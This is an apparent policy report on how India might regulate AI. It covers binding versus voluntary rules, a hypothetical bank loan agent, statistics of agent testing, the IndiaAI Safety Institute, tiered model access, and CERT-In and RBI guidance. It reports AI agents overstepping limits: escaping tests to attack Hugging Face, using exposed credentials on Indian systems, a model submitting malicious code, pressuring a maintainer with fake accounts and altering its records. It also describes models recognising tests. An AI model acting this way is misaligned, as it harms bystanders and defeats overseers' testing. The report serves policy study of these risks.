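The accord prompted the Press Trust of India, a news agency, to ask Indian industry figures whether India should have something similar. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) carried their answers on 4 October. They agreed that India should write its own framework, mostly citing how India uses AI. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat said India builds applications more than large foundation models, so an Indian commitment should ensure AI works reliably in Indian languages and does not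 exploit people who know little about the technology. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, was willing to draw on the American text and wanted an Indian commitment to include testing before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems and named people responsible for AI risks.

They disagreed on whether the framework should be binding. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), based on the same agency report, describes support for a "techno-legal" mixture of voluntary and binding measures. Srikanth Velamakanni, chairman of the technology industry association Nasscom and chief executive of the AI company Fractal, made the clearest call for binding rules. He called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient" and pointed to medicines and aviation, where he thinks competent regulators have built public trust without stopping innovation.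 His view carries some weight because he represents companies that would have to obey the rules, though Nasscom's smaller members may not agree with him.

Ganesh Gopalan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, said foreign frontier models should be subject to the same rules as Indian ones, because Indian AI companies compete with global ones for the same customers. His argument bears on Mangalwedhe's scheme. If binding rules for models began only when an Indian lab reached the frontier, and applied only to that lab, India would be penalising its own company for catching up. To avoid that, the rules would have to cover foreign developers from the same day, and India would then face the enforcement problem that Mangalwedhe had hoped to postpone.

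### A foreign model in an Indian bank's loan agent

Suppose an Indian bank builds an agent on an American company's model. The agent collects an applicant's documents, consults a credit bureau, and approves or refuses small loans without a human making the decision. Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe described their schemes only in outline, so the duties in this table are inferences from the powers and uses they named.

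| Stage | Padmanabhuni | Mangalwedhe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains and tests the model abroad | The regulator can demand tests and investigate incidents | Voluntary standards |
| The developer releases the model | The regulator can delay the release if the model is unsafe | Voluntary standards |
| The bank builds and tests the agent | Binding duties, if lending counts as high-risk | Binding duties on the bank |
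| The agent handles real applications | The regulator can investigate and order fixes from the bank or the developer | The bank answers to its regulator |
| The developer updates the model | The regulator can demand new tests | The bank must deal with the effects, if it knows about the update |

The two schemes work about equally well if the agent unfairly refuses certain applicants. For example, it might turn down women with irregular incomes more often than their repayment records justify. The bank can compare the agent's decisions with its records of what similar borrowers repaid. The developer has probably never seen an Indian loan file. Padmanabhuni wants tests to account for language, regional accent, gender, caste, religion and economic differences, and the bank is better placed to run most of them. Cases like this make Mangalwedhe's approach attractive.

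His scheme works less well when the fault is in the model itself. An update might make the model more persistent when it meets an obstacle, so that an agent that can't open an applicant's tax record finds an employee's password in a shared folder and uses it. The bank can take away the agent's access to the folder, but it can't retrain the model, and ten other banks may be using the same one. Each would have to discover the problem and work around it separately. The RBI might notice the pattern and tell them all to stop using the model, which would protect customers but also shut down services that mostly worked. Padmanabhuni's regulator could order the developer to repair the model, which would fix the fault for every bank if the developer obeyed.

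If the developer's agents broke into the bank during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the bank's duties as a deployer would be irrelevant, since it might not use that company's models at all. Mangalwedhe's scheme offers only voluntary standards for this case. Padmanabhuni's is better, but his regulator's strongest power is to delay a release, which would not restrain a model still in testing. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that drove most of the July attack. Ordering more tests of hacking ability could even increase the risk, because the agents escaped during such tests. The regulator would also need the power to set rules for how developers contain their experiments.

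Padmanabhuni's reliance on voluntary standards for low-risk uses leaves a smaller gap inside the bank. A regulator that classified systems by purpose would probably exempt an agent that books meeting rooms. But that agent could do considerable damage if the bank ran it on the same network as the loan agent and gave it access to staff calendars and email. Classifying agents by their access as well as their purpose would address this risk.

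### India's leverage over foreign developers

The EU has gone furthest in regulating developers based elsewhere. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

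These powers come close to what Padmanabhuni wants, but the July incident may show their limits. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). An Indian law copied from the European one would have the same uncertainty unless it explicitly covered harm from tests.

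India could likewise regulate through access to its market. Its data protection act of 2023 already covers companies abroad that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India. A developer with paying Indian customers risks losing them if it ignores an Indian regulator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that India was the company's second-largest market. If a developer has no office or assets in India, a fine would be hard to collect, so the regulator's realistic threat would be to block the service.

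Carrying out that threat would hurt India as well. Velamakanni wants safety measures that do not leave Indians without access to frontier models, and blocking a model would cut off that access. India's access also depends on American policy. Krishnan pointed out in July that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now "regulating access to certain frontier models". Washington might therefore withhold the same models that an Indian regulator was threatening to block.

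With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no service to block. If a bank runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer may earn nothing from India and have no reason to respond to the Indian government. India can then easily bind only the bank, which is the approach Mangalwedhe would prefer. It could still put indirect pressure on the developer. The RBI could, for example, allow banks to use a model for lending only if its developer had published specified test results or let an independent evaluator examine it. Developers that wanted Indian banks as customers would have a commercial reason to comply, and the RBI would not need to order a foreign company to do anything. But banks could not use their preferred model for lending if its developer refused, and a developer that sells worldwide might refuse because an Indian bank is a small customer.

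None of this helps an Indian company that a foreign developer's agents attack during a test. The developer may sell nothing in India, and the damage will have happened before India can respond. The government best placed to prevent such an attack is that of the country where the developer works, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress as they stood on 4 December, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

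Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like Padmanabhuni's power of delay, this check would come after the stage at which OpenAI lost control. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the July problem because it would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. India has no vote on these bills, and an American regulator would presumably worry about American victims first.

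Mittal prefers a global framework like the one for aviation. In that system, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft takes the lead in certifying it, other countries generally accept the certificate if it meets common minimum standards, and each country supervises its own airlines. Under a similar system for AI, the United States would inspect OpenAI and India would supervise its own banks. India could reject a certificate that fell below the agreed standard. Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe could probably both accept that arrangement. It depends on the United States agreeing to inspect its developers by law, and in September Trump was still telling reporters that developers should police themselves.

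## Independent testing of AI systems

Specialists who disagree about whom the rules should bind agree that India needs to be able to test AI systems itself. Mangalwedhe told Business Standard that independent testing is more urgent than another set of principles, and the regulator Padmanabhuni proposes could demand it. Chatterjee lists testing, safeguards and accountability among the things India lacks. Ravindran and Joshi want professionals from outside the developer to do the measuring, monitoring and inspection.

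Measuring, monitoring and inspecting are three separate jobs. Measuring means giving a system set tasks and counting what happens, monitoring means watching it in use, and inspecting means visiting the company to see how it works. OpenAI was measuring its own models in July when they escaped. More measurement probably would not have helped, though an inspector might have.

### How an outside test of an agent works

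An outside tester might want to know whether the bank's loan agent from the earlier example, if it can't open an applicant's tax record, will use a staff password that nobody gave it.

The tester first needs access to the bank's whole agent, in the version that will deal with customers, and a record of every action it takes. The developer can supply the bare model, but the bank runs that model with its own instructions, tools and permissions, which can change its behaviour a great deal. Without the record, a tester who could only submit applications and read the decisions would see that the loan was approved but would not learn about the stolen password.

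Then the tester chooses the tasks. Most should be ordinary loan files, because the bank wants to know how the agent handles ordinary work. Some should block the agent but leave it an improper way around, such as a locked tax record and a password in a shared folder. A few should contain an attack, such as a salary slip with a hidden instruction to approve the loan. The bank and the developer should not see the tasks beforehand, because they could tune the agent to pass.

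The tester also builds a closed copy of the bank's environment for the agent to work in, with invented customers, a mock credit bureau and passwords that work only inside the copy. The tester must also check any service that the copy shares with the outside world, since OpenAI's agents got out through the server that supplied their software packages.

The tester repeats every task many times because an agent may handle the same file well in one run and badly in the next. Models generate text partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can change how the agent does the rest of it. The tester also resets the copy after each run so that an agent can't leave notes for the next one.

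Before the first run, the tester writes down what counts as a failure. A program can check whether the agent opened the password file, but checking whether it treated an applicant fairly is harder and takes human graders or a comparison across many applicants' files. A careful tester also plants some known failures to find out how many the grading misses.

Someone then has to read the logs, because an agent can reach the right decision on a loan after breaking into an employee's account. This work is slow, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to leave most of it to AI agents. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Testers can still see what an agent did, but they may have to guess why.

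The last step is to decide how to act on the results. If the agent used the password in four runs out of 300, the bank could close the folder, the RBI could tell the bank not to use the agent for loans, or a regulator with Padmanabhuni's powers could delay the model's release. Whoever decides should set the threshold before seeing the results, since four failures will look more tolerable a week before launch. After an update to the model or its tools, the tester has to repeat at least part of the work.

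### What a clean result proves

Suppose instead that the agent never touched the password in 300 runs. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about 5%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't put the limit any lower.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, which gives exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If a bank runs its agent a million times, multiplying the ceiling on the failure rate by a million gives a ceiling on the expected number of failures.

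| Clean runs in the test | Highest failure rate not excluded | Expected failures in a million real runs, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the agent may never fail at all. But a tester can't tell from 300 clean runs whether they have that agent or one that would misuse a password thousands of times. The tester would need nearly 60 million clean runs to bring the chance of even one failure in the next million runs below 5%.

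The table usually understates the risk. If the grading catches only half of the failures, the ceiling after 300 clean runs doubles to 2%. A tester also learns much less from 300 runs of one loan file than from runs of 300 different files. Real failures may also come in clusters. If the tax department redesigns its website, for example, every copy of the agent could meet the same obstacle at the same time.

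Testers can do much better by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose one loan file in a thousand puts the agent in front of a locked record with a password nearby. If the tester runs that situation 300 times without a failure, the agent fails in fewer than 1% of such cases, or fewer than one in 100,000 of all files. The ceiling drops from 10,000 failures in a million runs to ten, with the same number of test runs. But the tester has to think of the situation first and know roughly how often it occurs, and few people would have thought to test whether agents would attack another company to learn how an exam was marked.

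Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Dasgupta (2026), in *‘World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety’*, that the field's testing tools are scientifically inadequate. Her criticism is sound for rare failures, which take many runs to detect, but much weaker for common ones, which a few hundred runs will find easily. A regulator therefore has better grounds for blocking a system that has failed a test than for certifying one that has passed.

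### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The politician Manish Tewari (2026) adds in his Deccan Chronicle column *Agentic AI* that the model altered its earlier records and considered taking on a new identity when challenged. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

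The British institute's test complicates the case for more independent testing, because the institute was set up to do this work and its test still reached an outside party. A new Indian institute would have less experience, and if one of its tests attacked a project abroad, India would have to answer for the harm rather than complain about it.

The objection is strongest against tests that combine hacking tasks, disabled safeguards and a live internet connection. The loan agent's test needs none of these. A tester can leave the bank's safeguards on, because the bank will use them, and can invent any people the agent might contact. Even tests of hacking ability can often use a simulated internet. However, a convincing simulation is expensive to build, and an agent may behave differently in it.

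The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. Testers therefore can't rely on warnings in the instructions or on a model's stated opinions to protect bystanders, and have to limit its network access and permissions instead.

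Advocates of testing can also reply that an untested agent will have its first opportunity to misbehave when it is dealing with real customers. This is a good argument for testing a bank's agent before the bank uses it, but a weaker one for testing a dangerous research model that the developer has no plans to release, because the test itself may be the main way for harm to reach the public. Tests of such models probably need their own rules, which should apply to government testers as well as companies.

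### Models that recognise a test

A second objection is that an agent may behave well because it has noticed the test. In the British replay, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. The attack rates alone can't show whether the models were better behaved, better at spotting the set-up, or both. OpenAI's newer models raise the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's document describing the model's tests, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

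If the loan agent recognises 80% of its test runs and always behaves properly when it does, only 60 of 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The ceiling on its real-use failure rate then rises from 1% to 3/60, or 5%, which allows 50,000 failures in a million runs instead of 10,000. If the agent recognises every test, no number of clean runs provides any such evidence. The tester doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

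Agents that recognise a test don't always behave better, though. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack because they knew they were being graded. Knowing about a test may therefore lead an agent to behave badly, as well as to hide bad behaviour.

Addressing one of these objections makes the other harder to address. The safest test environment uses invented people and mailboxes that lead nowhere, which makes it easier to recognise as a test, while the most realistic one is connected to the outside world. Testers can reduce this conflict by building tasks from real material. A bank has thousands of old loan files which, with the names and account numbers changed, would look much more like ordinary work than anything a tester could make up.

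Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can try to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. An Indian tester could do the same with an open-weight model, but would need the developer's cooperation to do so with a closed one.

The remaining option is to keep checking after launch. If the bank keeps its agent's logs and an outsider regularly reads a random sample, the sample comes from real work, so the agent has no artificial set-up to notice. The million real runs that made the 300 test runs look inadequate can then be used as evidence. However, by the time the outsider finds a failure, it may already have harmed a customer.

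### What foreign tests may miss in India

A test in London or San Francisco can show whether a model is good at hacking, but it is less likely to show how an agent treats a Dalit applicant from rural Bihar who speaks to it in a mixture of Hindi and English. Foreign evaluators have little reason to examine most of the Indian conditions that Padmanabhuni wants tests to cover, such as regional accents and caste. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Aneja (2026) makes the related argument that India's opportunity lies in making AI useful to people rather than in building the most advanced model, and that India therefore needs to measure the technology's impact properly.

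Caste is the clearest case. A loan file can reveal it through a surname, a village or a father's occupation without mentioning it. In *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (2025), Nilesh Christopher of MIT Technology Review tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, on sentences from Indian-BhED, a dataset of Indian stereotypes. The model had to fill a gap in each sentence with either "Brahmin", traditionally the highest caste group, or "Dalit", the people whom the caste system treated as untouchable. It picked the stereotype in 80 of 105 sentences, or 76%. An unbiased model would pick it about half the time, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 84%).

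About a hundred questions were enough to expose this bias, whereas 300 clean runs are too few to rule out a hacking attempt that happens once in a thousand runs. But filling gaps in sentences is a very different task from deciding on loans. A model that associates Dalits with sewage cleaning might still judge a Dalit applicant's repayment record correctly, and one that passes the sentence test might misjudge it. A tester could check by giving the bank's agent pairs of files that are identical except for the surname and comparing the decisions.

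If an AI agent approved 70% of one group and 65% of another, a tester comparing separate sets of files would need about 1,400 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating this one comparison in each of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution would take about 60,000 runs. Using matched pairs of files, identical except for the group, would reduce that number, but also comparing by religion, gender and income would increase it.

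An agent that takes applications by telephone can mishear an applicant's income before assessing the application, so testers need recordings of real speakers with different accents. Javed, Joshi, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) recorded English speech from 117 people in 65 places across India for *Svarah*. They tested eight speech-recognition systems on the recordings and found clear room for improvement.

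Poor applicants may share one phone with their family or, like many street vendors, have no salary slip. An agent that treats these facts as warning signs would refuse many of them without using their caste or religion, so a tester who only swapped surnames would miss the problem.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the obvious organisation to do this work, but in October 2026 it still had no formal constitution. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it in January 2025, as IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) records. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year programme to expand the country's AI industry.

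Its design reflects a debate from the year before. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, found Indian officials and business people split over the idea of an institute. Supporters wanted technical testing expertise that the government might lack, and an Indian voice in setting global standards. Sceptics feared another bureaucracy enforcing rules. Chaudhuri suggested a looser network for innovation, perhaps based at a university, that would leave regulation to the ministries. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model.

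The government chose a hub-and-spoke structure, with the hub in the IndiaAI Mission. Each partner organisation sets up a "cell" to do the work the hub assigns. In May 2025, IndiaAI invited applications from universities, research bodies, government agencies, start-ups and other companies, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July.

This arrangement suits Indian conditions quite well, because a university in Tamil Nadu can test AI systems in Tamil better than an office in Delhi can. It is less suited to frontier models, because a developer that hesitates to show an unreleased model to one government laboratory will hesitate more to show it to a dozen cells. Since companies can be partners, the hub would also have to ensure that no company tests a model it sells, uses or competes with.

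The mandate in that invitation covered research on tools and benchmarks, Indian frameworks and guidelines, training, and preparedness for new kinds of AI, but did not mention testing a particular company's model. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), a job advertisement that closed on 2 June 2026, assigns such testing to the director, who would oversee evaluation and red-teaming of systems "developed and deployed in India". That would cover the bank's loan agent but hardly a foreign developer's internal experiments. The director would also recruit the team and settle the scope of work for the institute, which the minister had announced 16 months earlier.

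Official accounts of the institute's progress have differed. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as already at work. Yet IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), a job advertisement with a deadline of 21 September, was for someone to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its institutional design. On 1 October the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add safety projects after the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a director since, and the institute does not appear to have published a test of any model.

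Funding is also modest. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament, the mission's budget is ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). Its Safe and Trusted AI programme, which includes the institute, gets ₹20.46 crore, or about 0.2%. The institute's own share is not public. Computing power gets more than 200 times as much as the programme, and even overheads and contingencies get five times as much. If one run of an agent cost ₹50 in computing and staff time, the three million runs in the last row of the table would cost ₹15 crore, nearly three-quarters of the programme's allocation.

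The programme has at least paid for research, with 13 projects by October 2026. The first eight include ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms from the organisation Civic Data Labs, and Track-LLM, a framework for testing language models from the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Center. None of the first eight projects' titles mention agents. In October 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that a committee had picked five more projects from over 400 proposals, on subjects including stress testing and bias audits.

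Mayank Vatsa, who spoke at the same conference as Shrivastava, is a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which runs one of those eight projects. He said India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), by a team led from IIT Bombay, is a counterexample if bias counts as a safety problem. It has 800 pairs of sentences in English and Hindi that cover caste, religion, gender and region, among other things. The team compared ten language models and found more bias towards most of the groups that combine two traits, such as gender and caste. Vatsa's complaint is more accurate for agents, because sentence pairs can't show what a system does with a password.

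India could start testing before the institute is complete. The RBI could ask a few banks to let university teams test their loan agents on old files, with the safeguards on and no outside connection. These tests would need no permission from foreign developers beyond ordinary commercial access, and they would cost little compared with a frontier evaluation. They would not show what happens inside a developer's laboratory in California. India would have to depend for that on the British institute or on investigators the developer agrees to admit.

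## Tiered access to powerful models and limits on what agents may do

Even careful testing can't rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred thousand runs, so the remaining protection is to limit who can use a powerful model and how much damage an agent could do with it. The summary above Ravindran and Joshi's article lists "tiered access rules" among India's needs without defining the term. Such rules could limit who gets a model, so that a bank's security team has a version that an anonymous customer can't have. They could also limit what an agent does, for example by letting it read an invoice freely but requiring a person's approval to pay it. Only a developer, or the government it answers to, can enforce limits on users, but the organisation that runs an agent can limit its actions without anyone's permission.

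### Restricting a model to vetted users

A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both those who repair software and those who attack it. In Founding Fuel, Dutta mentions an example that the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, used in April: Anthropic's Mythos model could find 271 undisclosed vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser on its own. Firefox's developers could use such a list to fix the browser, but a criminal who got it first could use it to break into people's computers.

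One response is to give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially limited access to selected organisations and defensive work, as columnist Lalitagauri Kulkarni recounts in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026).

Under tiered access, the developer checks who applicants are and what they want to do, and may ask for evidence that they own the systems they plan to examine. It can then give them a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. For example, a bank's security team could get a working attack on the bank's own payment software, while an ordinary customer would be refused. The developer monitors approved users and can close their accounts.

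Under tiered access, a criminal can still steal an approved user's account, and an employee of an approved company can misuse one. The developer also learns about the user's intentions from vetting, but very little about what an agent will do. OpenAI's own researchers would have been in the most trusted group under any such scheme, and their agents still attacked Hugging Face.

In an advisory of 15 October 2026 rated "critical", CERT-In disclosed that developers' agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code, and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of these cases only because the developers reviewed their own records and volunteered the information. Indian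 companies have therefore already been bystanders, as Hugging Face was. Limits on users would not have protected them, because the developers were running the agents themselves.

CERT-In also found criminals using open-source AI hacking tools to attack Indian targets for money. The tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Where victims had only partly repaired their systems, the attackers returned within days and attacked on a larger scale. Developers could not have kept these tools from the criminals by vetting users, because anyone can download them.

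Vetting may still be useful. The criminals may have used public tools because they could not get anything better, and CERT-In would find no trace of attacks that restrictions prevented.

### India's access to Claude Mythos

In June 2026 India seemed about to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic had extended it to more than 15 additional countries, including India, through selected companies and financial institutions. The RBI was still waiting for details about the participants. Its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the bank would work out with the government and other regulators how to use Mythos "once this opportunity opens up".

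The same month, the United States imposed export controls on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access to both models. Less than two weeks later, it restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, after strengthening its safeguards and agreeing to work more closely with the American authorities. An Indian bank that had planned its defences around the new models would have had to wait. It is unclear which Indian organisations used the earlier preview, or for how long.

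The UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, though, so at least one foreign government body had access within weeks. In return, its tests gave Anthropic information about the model. A working IndiaAI Safety Institute could make a similar offer, but the institute has not been able to announce a director, which puts it in a poor position to ask for access.

### Protection from misuse and dependence on foreign decisions

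India gains something from restricting access to the model even when its own defenders can't use it. Fixes made abroad to Firefox also protect its Indian users, and fewer criminals can use the model against Indian targets.

But an American company is unlikely to examine the software an Indian cooperative bank bought from a local supplier, or the system that holds a state's land records. If Indian defenders can't use the strongest models, some flaws in these systems will stay in place until an attacker with a comparable model finds them. How long that takes depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

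An Indian rule could solve only part of this problem. Parliament could, for instance, require developers to verify Indian customers who want a model's hacking abilities, much as banks have to verify account holders. That would make misuse harder, but it would also make work somewhat harder for students and independent researchers who find flaws without an employer to vouch for them. And Parliament can't in practice make Anthropic serve the RBI, or make Washington allow it.

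Kulkarni asks whether governments should let the market determine who gets access to powerful models or oversee access themselves, with licences where necessary. For a model trained in California, the American government will largely decide this. Kulkarni advises India to build institutions that can assess such models and determine when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. This is sensible, but those institutions would need access to restricted models to assess them.

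The economist Nitin Desai would rather reduce India's dependence on foreign AI. In *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 15 September 2026), he observes that the United States and China dominate AI development, and he wants India to promote successful models of its own and stop depending on computing power outside its borders. By his figures, India generates 20% of the world's data but holds only 3% of it.

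Much of Desai's case concerns political bias. He asked a Chinese model what happened in Tiananmen in 1989, and it declined to answer. Such bias matters less to a security team looking for flaws in its own code than whether a foreign government can cut off the model. A domestic model would remove that risk, but it would help defenders only if it were nearly as good at finding flaws as the models attackers use. India would then have to contain a powerful model during testing itself. Desai also concedes that the real test is whether Indians would choose a domestic model over the American and Chinese ones.

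An Indian bank could get some of the same independence sooner by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The model would probably be weaker than Mythos, but the bank would keep it even if relations with the developer's country worsened.

### Limits on an agent's actions

An Indian company can limit its own agents today, whichever country the model comes from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the security risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Privileges, meaning the access an organisation has given the agent, determine how much harm the other four can do, so they are the natural place to start. An attacker may, for instance, plant instructions in an email that an agent reads. If the agent can only sort the mail, obeying them may do little damage,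 but if it can also make payments, the attacker may be able to empty an account.

Organisations can use several kinds of limit, each with an obvious weakness:

- Read-only rights let an agent look at records without changing them. It can still leak what it reads.
- Spending limits cap a single payment, a day's total or both. They make a loss smaller but don't alert anyone to it.
- Human approval holds up an irreversible step, such as a payment or a deletion, until a person agrees. Someone who has to approve hundreds of steps a day may stop reading them.
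- Logs record what the agent did and which account it used. They mainly help investigators afterwards, unless someone or some program checks them as they come in.
- An emergency shutdown stops the agent and cancels its access. It can't recover money that has already gone, and somebody has to know that it is time to use it.

These limits have to be built into the systems around the agent because, as the British institute found in its replay, the wording of an agent's instructions may not change what it does. If the payment system itself rejects any amount above ₹1 lakh (₹100,000), the company doesn't have to rely on the agent to observe that limit.

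A company that shuts down an agent also has to replace any exposed credential the agent used, or the next agent can get in the same way. In the cases that developers disclosed to CERT-In, agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations.

### CERT-In's advice on agents

CERT-In began the year by concentrating on attackers. Its advisory of 26 April, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", warned that frontier models could find flaws, write attacks and coordinate several stages of a break-in with minimal human involvement, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert* reports that CERT-In also said such tools let even low-skilled criminals mount complex attacks, and that it wanted small businesses, among others, to strengthen their defences. A company with strong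 defences against intruders could still give its own agent far too much access.

The agency turned to organisations' own agents on 25 May, in CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Most of the Blueprint's 38 pages still deal with attackers, and agents get one row in a table of sixteen areas. In that row CERT-In advises organisations to:

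- define the agent's operational boundaries and permissions
- monitor it continuously and keep audit logs
- set up ways to override it and shut it down in an emergency.

Other rows of the table also apply to agents. CERT-In wants organisations to "restrict fully autonomous critical actions", check outside material for planted instructions, and limit what AI systems can execute. These are the right limits, but CERT-In does not define a critical action or suggest a sum above which a person should approve a payment. MeitY's committee left the same gap in 2025 when it recommended human review at critical decision points.

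The gap matters because CERT-In also recommends an "Agentic SOC", a security operations centre that uses AI agents to watch for attacks and respond quickly. It sets an indicative target of 12 hours, where feasible, for dealing with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in an important internet-facing system. A team that needs a person's approval for every step will struggle to meet that target. CERT-In suggests keeping human approval for critical actions, so each organisation has to decide where to accept the delay.

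Almost nothing in the Blueprint is binding. CERT-In writes that organisations "are encouraged to implement" its recommendations, and the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) describes the part about agents as advice. The exception is a reminder to report cyber incidents within six hours, a duty that comes from CERT-In's separate directions. The law firm JSA (2026) notes that the Information Technology Act lets CERT-In issue directions as well as guidelines and advisories. CERT-In could therefore have issued binding directions on agents instead of recommendations.

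CERT-In's later documents are not much clearer. It introduces its guidelines for technology suppliers as "compliance guidelines / recommendations", which leaves unclear whether suppliers must follow them. The October advisory warns organisations about attacks by agents but does not create a licensing or access regime.

In early November CERT-In issued guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems, with four tiers of risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the agency emphasised that its requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply equally to small firms and start-ups. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent damage, because an agent's access matters more than the size of the company running it. Compliance is also expensive for a company with ten employees. The guidelines do not specify their legal basis,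 the date they take effect or the consequences of ignoring them. Until CERT-In settles those points, a start-up's lawyer could reasonably treat the requirements as advice.

The October cases support CERT-In's emphasis on ordinary security. The agency found that the root weaknesses in all the recent incidents involving agents were conventional. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) mentions passwords and keys in source code, configuration files and the histories of public code repositories. An organisation can remove these without waiting for a law on AI, and doing so protects it against both agents and human attackers.

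### The RBI's demands on banks

The RBI issued advisories on AI-related cyber threats to commercial banks on 27 April and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises them clause by clause. The RBI wants institutions to treat any agent with access to their systems as a "privileged" identity, much like an administrator's account. The agent should have only the access it needs and pass through approval gates, and the institution should keep complete logs and regularly review the agent's rights. KPMG sells help with meeting these expectations, so it has an interest in presenting them as demanding, but its summary is more precise about agents than anything in the Blueprint.

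Under the advisory, the loan agent that met a locked tax record would have an account that can't open the shared folder containing an employee's password. The bank would also have to protect the password itself. If the agent obtained it another way, the log might contain only the employee's name, and investigators would first suspect the employee instead of the agent.

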